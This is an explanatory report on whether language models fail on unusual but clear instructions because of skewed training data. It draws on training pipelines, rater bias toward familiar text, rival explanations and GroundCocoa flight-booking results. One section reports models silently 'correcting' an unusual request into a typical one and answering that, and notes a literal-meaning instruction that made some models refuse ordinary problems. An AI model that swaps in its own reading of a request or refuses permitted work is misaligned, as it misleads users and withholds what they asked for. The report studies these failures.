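# Do language models fail on unusual instructions because their training data favours typical requests?

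## The claim and the background it needs

Large language models are programs that take in text and produce text. People use them to write, look things up, get advice and choose among options such as flights. A traveller typically asks for a ticket under $1,000 or with at most one layover. But some travellers want a ticket over $1,000, perhaps to use up a travel credit before it lapses, or at least two layovers, to see more cities on the way. The two layover requests involve the same logic, because a flight has at least two layovers exactly when it does not have at most one. A procedure that sorts flights correctly for one request therefore also works for the other, with the two groups swapped. Yet in some tests, language models have handled typical requests more accurately than unusual ones.

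A common explanation for failures on unusual instructions is that the training data favours typical requests. Models learn from text and requests that people have written, and both presumably include far more travellers who want cheap flights than travellers who want extra stops. In *GroundCocoa*, a flight-booking benchmark, Kohli, Kumar and Sun (2024) interpret a drop in accuracy on unusual requests as a sign of "a training bias towards more typical needs".

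In this report, a *typical request* is one of a kind that users make often. An *unconventional instruction* is of a kind that users seldom give, but it is clear and possible to satisfy. The definition excludes garbled and impossible instructions because models also fail on those, for reasons other than rarity. The *accuracy gap* is accuracy on typical requests minus accuracy on unconventional instructions, in percentage points. For example, a model that gets 80% of typical requests and 74% of unconventional instructions right has a gap of 6 points. The *skew explanation* is the hypothesis that the gap arises because unconventional instructions are rare in the training data.

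### How developers train a model, and where skew can enter

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and academic economists, divides the training of such a model into two phases. In *pretraining*, developers use an enormous body of text to adjust the model's internal weights so that it predicts each token from the ones before it. The resulting model continues text well but has no particular tendency to follow instructions. *Post-training* covers everything that follows and turns this predictor into an assistant.

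*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data anyone can download, whereas many developers keep theirs private. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, much of it text crawled from the web. A further 100 billion tokens, chosen to improve the models' coding, mathematics and general knowledge, already included some instructions and worked reasoning. The data is skewed partly because people on the web write about what people usually want. For example, there is far more advice on finding cheap flights than on finding expensive ones. Curation also skews the data. The Olmo team removed duplicates but included documents it rated higher in quality more than once, so a kind of text can be more or less frequent in the training mix than on the web.

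Post-training usually starts with *instruction tuning*, in which the model trains on example instructions paired with good responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the classic account. It describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT built from the pretrained model GPT-3. The team used about 13,000 prompts. Some came from customers trying out earlier versions on OpenAI's website, and about 40 contractors wrote the rest. The contractors had to write the first prompts because people seldom sent plain instructions to GPT-3. The team also removed near-duplicates and capped each customer at 200 prompts. The cap limits the influence of any one heavy user, but requests that few customers make will still be rare in the data. More than 96% of the data was in English.

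Annotators' responses could also introduce a bias toward typical requests. Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to infer what each user intended and to skip prompts whose task was very unclear. That is sensible advice for vague prompts, but an annotator who took "at least two layovers" for a mistake could answer the more usual request instead, giving the model an example of doing the same.

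Next comes *preference training*, which pushes the model toward responses that raters prefer. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict those rankings, and its scores then guided further training by reinforcement learning. Whatever the raters happen to like, the assistant drifts toward. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters like the familiar, and they model the reward for response *y* to prompt *x* as a sum of three parts. In simplified notation:

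reward = U(y) + α · log p(y) + noise

Here U(y) is the response's true usefulness, and p(y) is the probability that a model that has only been pretrained assigns to the response given the prompt. The weight α measures the preference for familiar text, which the paper calls typicality bias. Zhang and colleagues examined 6,874 pairs of responses that human raters had marked as equally correct, and found that the more probable response tended to get the higher helpfulness score. From these pairs, they estimated α at 0.57 using one pretrained model and 0.65 using another.

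By the same formula, a familiar wrong answer y_b beats an unfamiliar right answer y_a whenever

α · [log p(y_b) − log p(y_a)] > U(y_a) − U(y_b)

A strong enough preference for the familiar could therefore teach a model to offer the second traveller a direct flight. But the two options in each of the experiment's pairs were equally correct, so the experiment shows only that this preference breaks ties, not whether it can outweigh a plain error.

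According to *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), human raters and OpenAI's GPT-4 also favour longer responses, bold type, lists and an affirmative tone, GPT-4 usually more strongly. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces biases of this sort to the data that reward models learn from, and found that retraining on examples that ran against the bias reduced the models' average miscalibration by 6.9%. Models now do much of the rating, but *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that this makes the problem worse. It found that post-training makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely increases its preference for predictable writing when it acts as a judge. These findings concern the form of responses, so they bear on unconventional instructions only where the right response is itself unfamiliar.

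Some recent post-training doesn't rely on raters' preferences. For part of Olmo 3's training, a program checks the response, for instance against a known answer. This check doesn't reward responses for being familiar, but people still decide which tasks to include. Ettinger and colleagues write that their Instruct model "prioritizes typical user needs", meaning mainly short answers and the use of outside tools.

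### What people ask for

Contractors sorted the prompts in one of the InstructGPT datasets into ten uses. The most common were generating text (45.6%), open question answering (12.4%) and brainstorming (11.2%). The least common included classification (3.5%), questions about a supplied text (2.6%) and extracting information (1.9%). These figures are now dated, since they describe what early customers asked for before ChatGPT existed.

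Chatterji and colleagues used a far larger sample, drawing one message from each of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations held between May 2024 and June 2025. A model sorted the messages into 24 categories under seven topics. Three topics made up about 77% of use: practical guidance (about 29%), writing (about 24%) and information-seeking (about 24%). Among the smaller categories, computer programming accounted for 4.2% of messages, mathematical calculation for 3%, data analysis for 0.4%, and games and role play for 0.4%.

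Consumers sent ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so even a 0.4% share is roughly ten million messages a day. A kind of request can be a small proportion of the total and still appear many times. Anyone who attributes the failures to skewed training data has to say whether the proportion or the count matters.

Later releases show much the same order. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts the number of users above one billion and finds that guidance, writing and information-seeking still lead, while multimedia has reached 7.8% of messages. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) extends the series to September 2026 but leaves out company accounts and Codex, the firm's coding agent, so it probably understates business and technical use. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) sorts messages into 53 categories and finds that within six months of signing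 up, users double the number of distinct tasks they have tried.

Sorting requests into finer categories reveals a longer tail of uncommon ones. Anthropic (2026), in the March edition of its Economic Index, matched a million conversations with its Claude models to a US government catalogue of job tasks. The ten most common tasks accounted for only 19% of conversations on the consumer site, down from 24% three months earlier. Among developers who build Claude into their own software, the top ten accounted for 33%. The June edition (Anthropic, 2026) sorted conversations into more than 30 types by what they produced. Explanations were the most common at 17%, followed by documents at 15% and guidance at 11%.

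These shares can't show how much of this is unconventional, because they count topics, tasks and products. Both travellers want a flight, so their requests fall into the same category, even though one constraint points in opposite directions. Constraints themselves are common. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), a study of prompts that developers have written into their software, classes a third of all instruction blocks as constraints and finds at least one instruction about what *not* to do in roughly 31% of prompts. Nearly 14% of prompts contain five or more constraints. A model therefore gets plenty of practice at obeying limits, but these counts don't show how often the limits go against what people usually want.

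Usage also differs from training data. Chatterji and colleagues excluded users who had opted out of sharing their messages for training, which brings their sample closer to the pool OpenAI could draw from. But it is still a sample of what people typed, and the developer decides what to include in training and how often.

### Distribution shift

Machine learning has a standard vocabulary for the mismatch between training and use. Let x be an input and y the correct response to it. Training inputs come from a distribution P and test inputs from a distribution Q. Any difference between the two is a *distribution shift*. *Covariate shift* is the special case in which

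P(x) ≠ Q(x), while P(y | x) = Q(y | x)

In words, the proportions of inputs change, but the correct response to each input stays the same. In the flight example, one training prompt in ten thousand might ask for extra layovers, while half of the test prompts do. P and Q would then differ sharply, but the right flight for any given prompt would not change.

*Language Models* (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023), an introduction for general readers, gives an example of a change that is not covariate shift. The remark that something "runs for a long time" is doubtful praise for a film but good news about a battery-operated toothbrush. A system that sees only the sentence, and moves from film reviews to product reviews, meets the same x with a different correct y. Under covariate shift, the correct y for each x stays the same, so what the system learned still holds, and the only worry is that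 it learned too little.

Ouyang and colleagues tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, using about a million examples from each, and compared the resulting models with a GPT-3 tuned on about 13,000 of their own prompts. On customers' prompts, the model tuned on the smaller set did slightly better. Public collections lean toward tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and question answering, but those made up only about 18% of what customers wanted. The result suggests that the mix of tasks matters but doesn't prove it, because the datasets also differed in other ways, including the variety of their inputs.

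Language models are trained in stages on different data, so an instruction can be rare in one stage and common in another. InstructGPT could answer questions about computer code and sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English, although both were very rare in its fine-tuning data. GPT-3, the model it was fine-tuned from, had already been trained on web text that included code and other languages. Rarity in one stage therefore does not by itself cause failure, and "rare in the training data" is ambiguous unless the stage is named.

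A gap in accuracy between typical and unusual requests can go unnoticed when a test contains few unusual ones. Overall accuracy equals accuracy on typical requests minus the gap multiplied by the share of unusual requests. If the gap is 20 percentage points and 1% of the test prompts are unusual, overall accuracy is 0.2 points below accuracy on typical requests. Researchers who want to see the gap have to include more unusual requests on purpose.

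### Rare task, rare wording, rare answer

An instruction can be rare in more than one way. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) start from the fact that pretraining rewards models for predicting probable text. They consider separately how probable the task, the input and the correct output are.

*Task frequency* is how often a kind of task appears in the training data. McCoy and colleagues give the example of a simple cipher that shifts every letter along the alphabet. A shift of 13 places is over a hundred times more common in internet text than a shift of 12, though decoding takes the same steps. Among travellers, asking for a more expensive ticket is a rare task. A common task can also be put in rare wording. "The fare must be strictly bounded above by $1,000" expresses the most common wish among travellers in words that few of them would choose. *Output probability*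 is how likely the correct answer is as a piece of text, whatever the question was. An ordinary request in ordinary words can have a rare answer, as when the cheapest flight has three stops and departs at four in the morning. They also point out that 30 appears far more often in text than 29, which matters if a model has to count 29 letters.

The three kinds of rarity are easy to confuse. "At least two" is an everyday phrase, and "over $1,000" must appear in many complaints about air fares, so a search for the words would make the second traveller's request look common. The request is actually rare, and its correct answer may be rare too, since few people recommend a two-stop route. If a model gets such a request wrong, either the rare task or the rare answer could be the cause, so a fair test has to vary one while holding the other fixed.

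### Three claims in one

The skew explanation contains three claims, and they need separate evidence.

One part of the claim is that accuracy drops on unconventional instructions. To show this, researchers need typical and unconventional items of equal difficulty, with the same number of conditions to check and options to choose from. Otherwise, the drop may be due to a difference in difficulty.

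The claim also requires that the instruction is in fact rare in the training data. Showing this takes a count in a named body of text, for a named stage of training. Researchers often rely on judgement instead. Kohli and colleagues, for example, describe the unusual wishes they use as unlikely to appear often in pretraining, which is plausible, but they don't support it with a count. Open releases such as Olmo 3 make counting possible. If a model's data is secret, outsiders can at best count in a public corpus and assume that the private one resembles it.

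The last claim is that this rarity causes the drop in performance. Showing that performance drops on unusual instructions and that they are rare in the training data does not establish this, because unusual instructions differ from usual ones in other ways, any of which might cause the drop. The most direct test is to train two copies of a model on data that differs only in how many travellers ask for extra layovers. If the skew explanation is right, the copy trained on more of these requests should show a smaller drop.

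## Why rare requests might be handled worse, and the rival explanations

Rarity could plausibly make models fail on unusual requests in three ways. Training may teach rare tasks only partly, a model may lean toward what people usually mean, and human raters may reward familiar answers. All three could operate in the same model, and they call for different remedies. Four rival explanations predict much the same gap in performance from causes other than rarity.

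### Training minimises the average loss

The *loss* is a number that measures how badly a model predicts its training data, and training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss over all examples. Suppose 99 requests in every 100 ask for few layovers and one asks for many. Then

average loss = 0.99 · L_common + 0.01 · L_rare

A one-point improvement on the common kind lowers the average by 0.99 points, while the rare kind would have to improve by 99 points to lower it as much. So where the two kinds compete, training favours a small improvement on the common kind even when it makes the model much worse on the rare kind.

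The argument is older than today's language models. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, used it to explain why speech recognisers with high overall accuracy do badly on minority accents. They also described a feedback loop in which people who get poor results stop using the system, so they supply less data for the next round of training, and the results for those who remain get worse. Something similar could happen to the traveller who asks for extra stops, keeps getting direct flights and gives up asking.

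But do the two kinds of request compete at all? If a model has room to learn both, training lowers both losses and the 99-to-1 ratio costs nothing. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, worked out when room runs out, using a simple network that learns a mixture of artificial tasks. Each task depends on a number of features, and the network can hold only N features in total. The *utility* of a feature is

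utility = (the task's share of the training data) × (the feature's importance to that task)

They proved that the best network keeps the N features with the highest utility. For example, a common task might have a 99% share and a rare one 1%, with the importance of each task's features falling as 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The rare task's top feature then has a utility of 0.01, just ahead of the common task's tenth feature at 0.0099. A network with room for nine features uses all nine for the common task. It needs room for ten to learn the rare task's top feature, and room for 21 to learn the second.

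Size also affects whether a network retains what it learns. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, small networks learned a little from each example of the rare task, then lost it as further training on the common tasks overwrote it. Larger networks had already nearly mastered the common tasks, so those tasks produced only weak updates, and the networks retained what they had learned about the rare task until the next example. The team found the same pattern in language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters (adjustable weights), pretrained on ordinary text with new tasks mixed in. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both infrequent and complex.

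The previous section left open whether the proportion or the number of rare examples matters. The proportion matters a great deal when a model has limited capacity. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) compare such a model to someone packing a knapsack, who takes whatever offers the most value for the space. They trained small models on web text mixed with invented biographies. When biographies made up a fifth of the mix, a model with 70 million parameters recalled almost none of them, even after training on each one about 3,000 times. Its accuracy began to rise only once their share passed about 30%. The team saw a similar threshold when they replaced the biographies with exercises in calculating the slope of a line.

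Those biographies are an extreme case, because knowing where one invented person was born tells the model nothing about the next. Huang and colleagues' theory likewise assumes that no two tasks share a feature. When tasks share features, the disadvantage of being rare shrinks and may disappear, because every task that uses a shared feature adds to its utility. To find flights with at least two layovers, a model has to read each itinerary, count the stops and compare the count with a number. Requests for at most one layover give it practice in all of these steps. Only the direction of the comparison differs, and the model gets plenty of practice with "at least" elsewhere, for instance in minimum ages and deposits.

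Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that models acquire skills one by one, in order of how often they are needed in the training data. On that view, how well a model handles a request depends on how common the required skills are, not on how common the request is. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that this account usually treats skills as independent and leaves out how they build on each other. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) does address combinations of skills, and predicts that making a model about ten times larger doubles the number of skills it can combine equally well.

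The average-loss argument is therefore strongest when the model is small and the rare task has its own facts or rules. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys many such cases, including rare diseases and local statutes. The argument is much weaker when a large model is asked for extra layovers, because nearly every step is familiar from other requests.

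### Weighing the words against what people usually want

A model with all the necessary skills could still misread the request. This account comes from McCoy and colleagues, who treat the model's task as a problem in Bayesian inference. Before reading the crucial words, the model has a *prior*, a set of probabilities reflecting what people usually say. The words then supply evidence, and the two multiply:

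odds after reading = prior odds × odds from the evidence

Suppose that 50 travellers want few layovers for every one who wants many, and that the words "at least two layovers" favour the "many" reading by 200 to 1. The odds are then 200 to 50, or 4 to 1, in favour of "many". If the model chooses between readings in proportion to their probability, one answer in five is wrong, even though the request is clear.

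For a typical request, the prior and the evidence both favour the correct reading. If the wording favours "few" by 200 to 1, a prior of 50 to 1 raises the odds to 10,000 to 1, so the model almost never errs. Its accuracy is then about 20 percentage points lower on unusual requests, even though they are just as clear and the model has the skill to carry them out. To get 99% of them right, it would need wording that favoured the unusual reading by 4,950 to 1.

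The result in this example depends on how the model turns probabilities into an answer. A model that always chose the more probable reading would get every request right at odds of 4 to 1. It would fail only when the evidence fell below 50 to 1, perhaps because the key phrase was in the middle of a long prompt. The same prior can therefore cause occasional errors on every unusual request or consistent errors on a few of them.

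McCoy and colleagues argue that a prior matters even when the text has only one correct reading, because a model's estimate of how well the words fit each reading is never perfect. Some probability remains on the wrong reading, and the prior multiplies it. They claim that a system trained to predict text will behave roughly as if it stored a prior and looked it up, not that the network actually does this.

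Two recent results fit this account. For *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), researchers wrote 500 everyday scenarios, each with two options, and stated in the prompt the constraint that decided between them. Models sometimes followed a more salient cue instead. Error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek's chat model, and at least one of the four failed on 42% of the scenarios. In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026), coding models obeyed constraints more than 99% of the time when these matched the usual way of writing the code. Compliance was 9.3 percentage points lower for counter-intuitive constraints, regardless of how the researchers formatted them.

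Tests with made-up words provide small but more telling evidence. If familiar words trigger a model's prior, unfamiliar ones should weaken its effect. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports tests of an older ChatGPT model on counter-intuitive instructions, some of which used made-up words. These words occasionally hurt performance but more often improved it. That is hard to explain if the model simply lacked the skill, since nonsense words don't teach it anything.

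### Raters reward familiar text

In Zhang and colleagues' formula for typicality bias, given in the previous section, the reward is U(y) + α · log p(y) + noise. What does a model learn from this reward?

Preference training usually balances two aims. It raises the expected reward, and it penalises the model for drifting away from the probabilities it started with. A number β sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution to this problem has a known form:

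p_new(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Substituting the biased reward turns the α term into an extra power of p(y), and the noise cancels because it is the same for every response to a given prompt. This leaves

p_new(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(U(y) / β)

Without typicality bias, α is 0 and the exponent is 1. A positive α raises the exponent above 1, which shifts probability from less likely responses to more likely ones.

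Suppose two responses are equally useful, and the pretrained model gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%. If α equals β, the exponent is 2. Squaring the probabilities gives 0.64 and 0.04, and rescaling these to add up to 1 gives about 94% and 6%. The model now produces the less familiar response about a third as often as before.

An unconventional instruction usually has a right answer, so usefulness isn't equal. By the same formula, if the right answer starts at 20% and a familiar wrong one at 80%, the right answer comes out ahead only when

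U(right) − U(wrong) > (α + β) · log 4

Log 4 is about 1.39. When α equals β, typicality bias doubles the advantage in usefulness that the right answer needs. If raters mark down a wrong flight heavily, the right answer easily has that advantage, and the bias matters only for close calls. If they barely notice the error, the bias could decide the outcome.

Zhang and colleagues estimated α from pairs of equally correct responses in HelpSteer, a dataset in which human raters scored correctness and helpfulness separately. They fitted a regression that predicts which response in a pair was rated more helpful from the difference in log probability, and α is the coefficient on that difference. A response one standard deviation more probable than its rival was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to get the higher helpfulness score than one that was a standard deviation less probable.

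They then repeated the analysis on all 28,283 pairs, including those where one response was more correct, and adjusted statistically for correctness. The estimates fell from 0.57 and 0.65 to 0.46 and 0.49. Familiarity therefore still has some effect on preferences when correctness differs, although the result doesn't show how large an error it can outweigh. These estimates can't be put directly into the exponent, because the regression used the average log probability per token, while the derivation uses the log probability of the whole response. Equal correctness scores also don't guarantee equal quality, so part of the apparent preference for familiar text may be a preference for clear writing.

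*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (September 2026) suggests that model judges acquire little of this preference from post-training. In the two families of small open models it followed, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, no trained judge's preference for the more predictable of two stories was even one percentage point stronger than its pretrained ancestor's. The data do not rule out an increase of about five points on the pairs that differed most. The result does not contradict Zhang and colleagues, because their estimate concerns human raters and the judge study's main experiment had none.

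Another result in that study is harder to reconcile with typicality bias. Nearly all of the increase in the stories' predictability, as measured by an outside model, came with instruction tuning, before preference training began. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026), however, cites work that attributes most of the loss of variety to preference training. It also cites researchers who traced one stock story, about a character called Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in a single model's post-training data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on examples can narrow or widen a model's output, depending on the model and the dataset. Raters' taste is probably one of several causes of narrow output.

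The narrowing can also be partly reversed without retraining. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for several responses with a probability for each, diversity in creative writing rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, so the models could evidently still produce the unusual responses. But nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks like creative writing, where many answers are good and typicality bias can therefore affect the choice more than in a task with few good answers, such as a flight search.

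### Rival explanations

**The unusual task is harder in itself.** Suppose a typical traveller wants at most one layover, an unusual one wants at least two, and 17 of the 20 available flights have at most one. A model that picked a flight at random would satisfy the typical traveller 85% of the time and the unusual one 15% of the time. The mix of flights alone would produce that 70-point gap. Unusual tasks can also involve extra steps or rules that are harder to apply. If difficulty fully explains the gap, the gap should disappear when both requests need the same steps and have the same number of suitable flights.

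Adding training examples is a less useful way to distinguish between the explanations, because practice helps with hard tasks as well as rare ones. In Huang and colleagues' theory, rarity and complexity have the same effect, since both lower the utility of a task's features. A better test would give typical and unusual requests equal shares of the training data. The performance gap should then close if skewed data caused it, but remain if unusual requests are harder.

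**The model treats the request as a mistake.** A travel agent who hears "at least two layovers" may ask whether the customer meant "at most". A model may instead silently correct the request and answer the more plausible version. The correction is sometimes right. Suppose that travellers who want few layovers outnumber those who want at least two by 50 to 1, and that one in 200 of the first group writes "at least two" by mistake. Mistakes then account for one in five of the requests for at least two layovers. A model that took every such request literally would get one in five wrong, while a model that corrected them all would get four in five wrong.

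This rival resembles the prior account and uses the same arithmetic, but they differ in what should happen when the user rules out a mistake. If the model is deliberately repairing requests, adding a sentence such as "I mean this literally" should stop nearly all of the repairs. On the prior account, the sentence is only further evidence, so it should reduce the errors but may not end them. If the model never learned the task, the sentence should make hardly any difference.

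Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, ran this test on 158 pairs of simple problems in Chinese, each pairing a classic problem with a version that had one small but decisive change. For example, two cars that had been driving toward each other now drive apart, and the question is still when they will meet. Models scored on average 52 points lower on the changed versions. Telling them that the problems were correct and that they should strictly follow the literal meaning raised those scores by only about 5 points. OpenAI's o1 gained more than most, rising from 30% to 41%.

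So repair explains some of these models' failures, but not most of them. The instruction also made some models pedantic enough to refuse to answer ordinary problems, and Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the originals fell from 82% to 44%. The result is limited as evidence about unconventional instructions because the models date from early 2025 and 32 of the changed problems have no solution, whereas an unconventional instruction can by definition be satisfied.

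**The wording is ambiguous or negated.** A request for "at least two layovers" is ambiguous for a return trip with one stop each way, because layovers could be counted per direction or across the whole trip. A model could fail by counting differently from the person who marks the test. Unusual requests are also more natural to phrase as negatives, such as "not a direct flight", and *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* suggests that models follow "use X" more reliably than "do not use Y".

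Researchers can test the negation explanation by rewording both requests. If negation causes the errors, "two or more stops" should restore accuracy on the unusual request, and "no more than one stop" should lower it on the typical one. If rarity causes them, the rewording should change little. Negation and rarity can also interact. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined how one open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, handles orders not to use a particular word. The order made the forbidden word less probable when the model complied, but the reduction was much smaller or absent when it failed. Failures were linked to words that were already highly probable before the order, which suggests that negation has a weak effect and tends to fail when it opposes what the model would usually write.

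**The model has the skill but starts on the wrong method.** A person asked whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash sees that the car has to come along. *BrainBench* (2026) collects questions like this, in which the usual advice for similar situations is wrong. Models averaged 40% on the questions with an unstated physical requirement. The paper attributes these failures to models following the usual advice, such as walking when a trip is short, despite having the relevant knowledge. In the flight example, a model might sort the list by number of stops, as it would for most travellers, and recommend the first flight.

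*BrainBench* attributes the habit to millions of training examples, so this rival explanation also traces the failure to the data. Under this explanation, however, the model doesn't lack practice in the rare task. A hint about method can test the difference. If the habit is the cause, adding an instruction to count the stops on each flight before choosing should raise accuracy on the unusual request to the level for typical requests. A model that had never learned to count stops would gain much less from the hint.

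More thinking might also help by giving the model a chance to correct a bad start, but the results are mixed. *Thinking mode* is a setting in which the model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) found that o1, which works this way, scored almost equally on the common and rare versions of most tasks, though a gap returned when sorting became harder. On Yan and colleagues' changed problems, however, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25% with thinking and 27% without. The results may differ because the o1 tasks state the procedure and require the model to carry it out carefully, whereas the changed problems require it to recognize that the familiar procedure no longer applies. A model that starts with the wrong method can reason at length and still get the wrong answer.

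### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the expected effect on the accuracy gap when researchers change one thing at a time. "Matched difficulty" means that both requests need the same steps and have equally many suitable answers. No single column separates all seven explanations, and more than one may be true of the same model. Adding training examples is an especially poor way to separate them on its own, because almost every explanation predicts some improvement. It gives better evidence about skew once researchers have matched the difficulty and wording and ruled out a misunderstanding.

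| Explanation | Matched difficulty | Added rare training examples | "I mean this literally" | More thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | Gap remains, mostly in small models | Gap shrinks, perhaps only above a threshold share | Little effect | Helps if the task breaks down into familiar steps |
| Prior over usual requests | Gap remains | Gap shrinks as the prior shifts | Gap shrinks | Helps if the model returns to the exact words |
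| Raters' taste for the familiar | Gap remains, and grows during preference training | Gap shrinks if raters reward the unusual answers | Little effect | Little effect |
| Harder task | Gap disappears | Accuracy rises, but a gap remains at equal shares | No effect | Gap shrinks |
| Repair of a supposed mistake | Gap remains | Gap shrinks if the examples show literal answers | Gap nearly disappears | Could help or hurt |
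| Ambiguous or negated wording | Gap remains until the wording matches too | Gap shrinks if the examples use the same wording | Little effect | Some help |
| Wrong solution method | Gap remains | Gap shrinks if the examples teach when to switch | Little effect | Helps only if the model questions its first approach |

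## Comparing usual and unusual requirements within one benchmark

The simplest way to look for an accuracy gap is to sort one benchmark's questions into usual and unusual requests and compare a model's scores on the two groups. GroundCocoa, the flight-booking benchmark behind the example of the two travellers, allows this comparison. *Cleared for Takeoff?* (Kohli and Sun, 2024) first described it, and Kohli and colleagues published a fuller version in 2025. They built it mainly to test reasoning about complicated conditions and compared usual and unusual requests as a secondary analysis, so the two groups may differ in other ways too.

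### Building the questions

The researchers picked pairs of airports from a list of the 50 busiest and collected real flights between them from Google Flights. They recorded 11 attributes of each flight: airline, ticket class, travel date, departure time, arrival time, total travel time, price, number of layovers, layover locations, layover times, and carbon emissions compared with the average for the route.

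To create a request, a program picks between two and six attributes at random and connects them with random logic. It treats each attribute as a condition that is either true or false, then picks two or three combinations of true and false that the traveller will accept. For example, the conditions might be "under $1,000" and "economy class", and the traveller might accept either a cheap ticket outside economy or an expensive one in economy. Algebra software turns the accepted combinations into a short list of either-or statements, all of which must hold:

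(under $1,000 OR economy) AND (NOT under $1,000 OR NOT economy)

Each time an attribute appears in the list, the program draws a new limit for it, so one statement might cap the price at $12,400 and another at $500. Templates turn the statements into English, and GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, rewrites them to sound natural. The researchers then check every request against the original conditions. One of the simplest requests is for a flight that "either has multiple layovers or is in economy class", and that is not first class if it is non-stop.

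Finally, the program combines one flight that satisfies the request with four that don't, and the model has to pick the right one. The researchers call the text of a request a *query*, and a query together with five flights a *sample*. They reused most queries with several sets of flights, which gave them 4,849 test samples from 728 queries.

Every sample has exactly one right option out of five, so a model that guesses at random would score about 20% in both groups. This removes one rival explanation from the previous section, where far fewer flights satisfied the unusual request. The samples could still differ in difficulty, because the wrong flights may come closer to fitting some requests than others.

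### Sorting requests into regular and atypical

Kohli and colleagues label a query "atypical" if it contains at least one of three requirements:

- carbon emissions above the average for the route
- a price above some minimum
- a number of layovers above some minimum

They call all other queries "regular". They chose the three requirements by judgement, and acknowledge that the choice was partly subjective and the list is incomplete. They also note that ordinary requirements can combine into a strange request, as when a traveller wants low emissions only if the flight leaves after 7 pm.

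The examples in their paper suggest that the labels are quite rough. One template specifies a travel time of more than 22 hours and 30 minutes, and one query specifies layovers only in Bangkok, each lasting at least five and a half hours. Few travellers want either, yet neither meets any of the three criteria for "atypical". Because the program combines conditions at random, hardly any of the regular queries are things a traveller would say. For example, one traveller objects to business class only if the flight arrives before 3:45 pm.

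An atypical requirement may also have no effect on the answer. An economy flight with one stop satisfies a traveller who wants multiple layovers or economy class. Another query asks for at least one stop if any layover lasts more than two hours, but every flight with a layover has at least one stop. The logic can also reverse a typical condition such as "under $600" into "$600 or more", and the paper doesn't specify whether the labels count that as a minimum price.

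Rough labels put some requirements in the wrong group, which makes the two groups more alike. If rare requirements do cause failures, the measured gap between the groups would therefore tend to be too small.

### What the models scored

The newest model that Kohli and colleagues tested, Meta's Llama 3.1, came out in July 2024. There appear to be no published GroundCocoa results for models released in 2025 or 2026, so the figures below can't show whether current models have the same gap. The researchers also excluded methods in which the model writes a program to filter the flights, and those methods might have narrowed the gap.

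The table shows accuracy in percent. "Direct" means the model received only the question. In the other rows, the prompt also contained a worked example with step-by-step reasoning about either five flights or two. The paper gives no margins of error, so those in the last column are this report's calculations. These margins are too narrow because they are calculated as if all samples were independent, as explained below.

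| Model and prompt | Regular | Atypical | Gap (points) | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, direct | 64.66 | 58.81 | 5.85 | ±2.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, five flights explained | 65.07 | 61.51 | 3.56 | ±2.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, two flights explained | 67.77 | 65.62 | 2.15 | ±2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, direct | 59.57 | 55.64 | 3.93 | ±2.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, five flights explained | 58.37 | 57.67 | 0.70 | ±2.8 |
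| Llama 3.1 70B, two flights explained | 60.22 | 58.66 | 1.56 | ±2.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, direct | 45.79 | 42.48 | 3.31 | ±2.9 |
| Gemini Pro, direct | 42.79 | 40.46 | 2.33 | ±2.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, direct | 33.66 | 35.25 | −1.59 | ±2.7 |
| Mistral 7B, direct | 25.70 | 26.10 | −0.40 | ±2.5 |
| Llama 2 70B, direct | 24.13 | 21.63 | 2.50 | ±2.4 |
| Llama 2 13B, direct | 16.33 | 16.06 | 0.27 | ±2.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, direct | 14.56 | 14.66 | −0.10 | ±2.0 |

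Kohli and colleagues infer a "training bias" from GPT-4 Turbo's drop of almost six points. In 2024, Kohli and Sun had called it a "pretraining bias". The later wording is more cautious, because these models had also gone through post-training.

The weakest models show no drop in accuracy on the atypical queries, but this is very little evidence about what causes the drop in stronger models. Llama 2 7B and 13B scored below the 20% expected from guessing, and a model that can't solve the regular queries has no accuracy to lose on the atypical ones.

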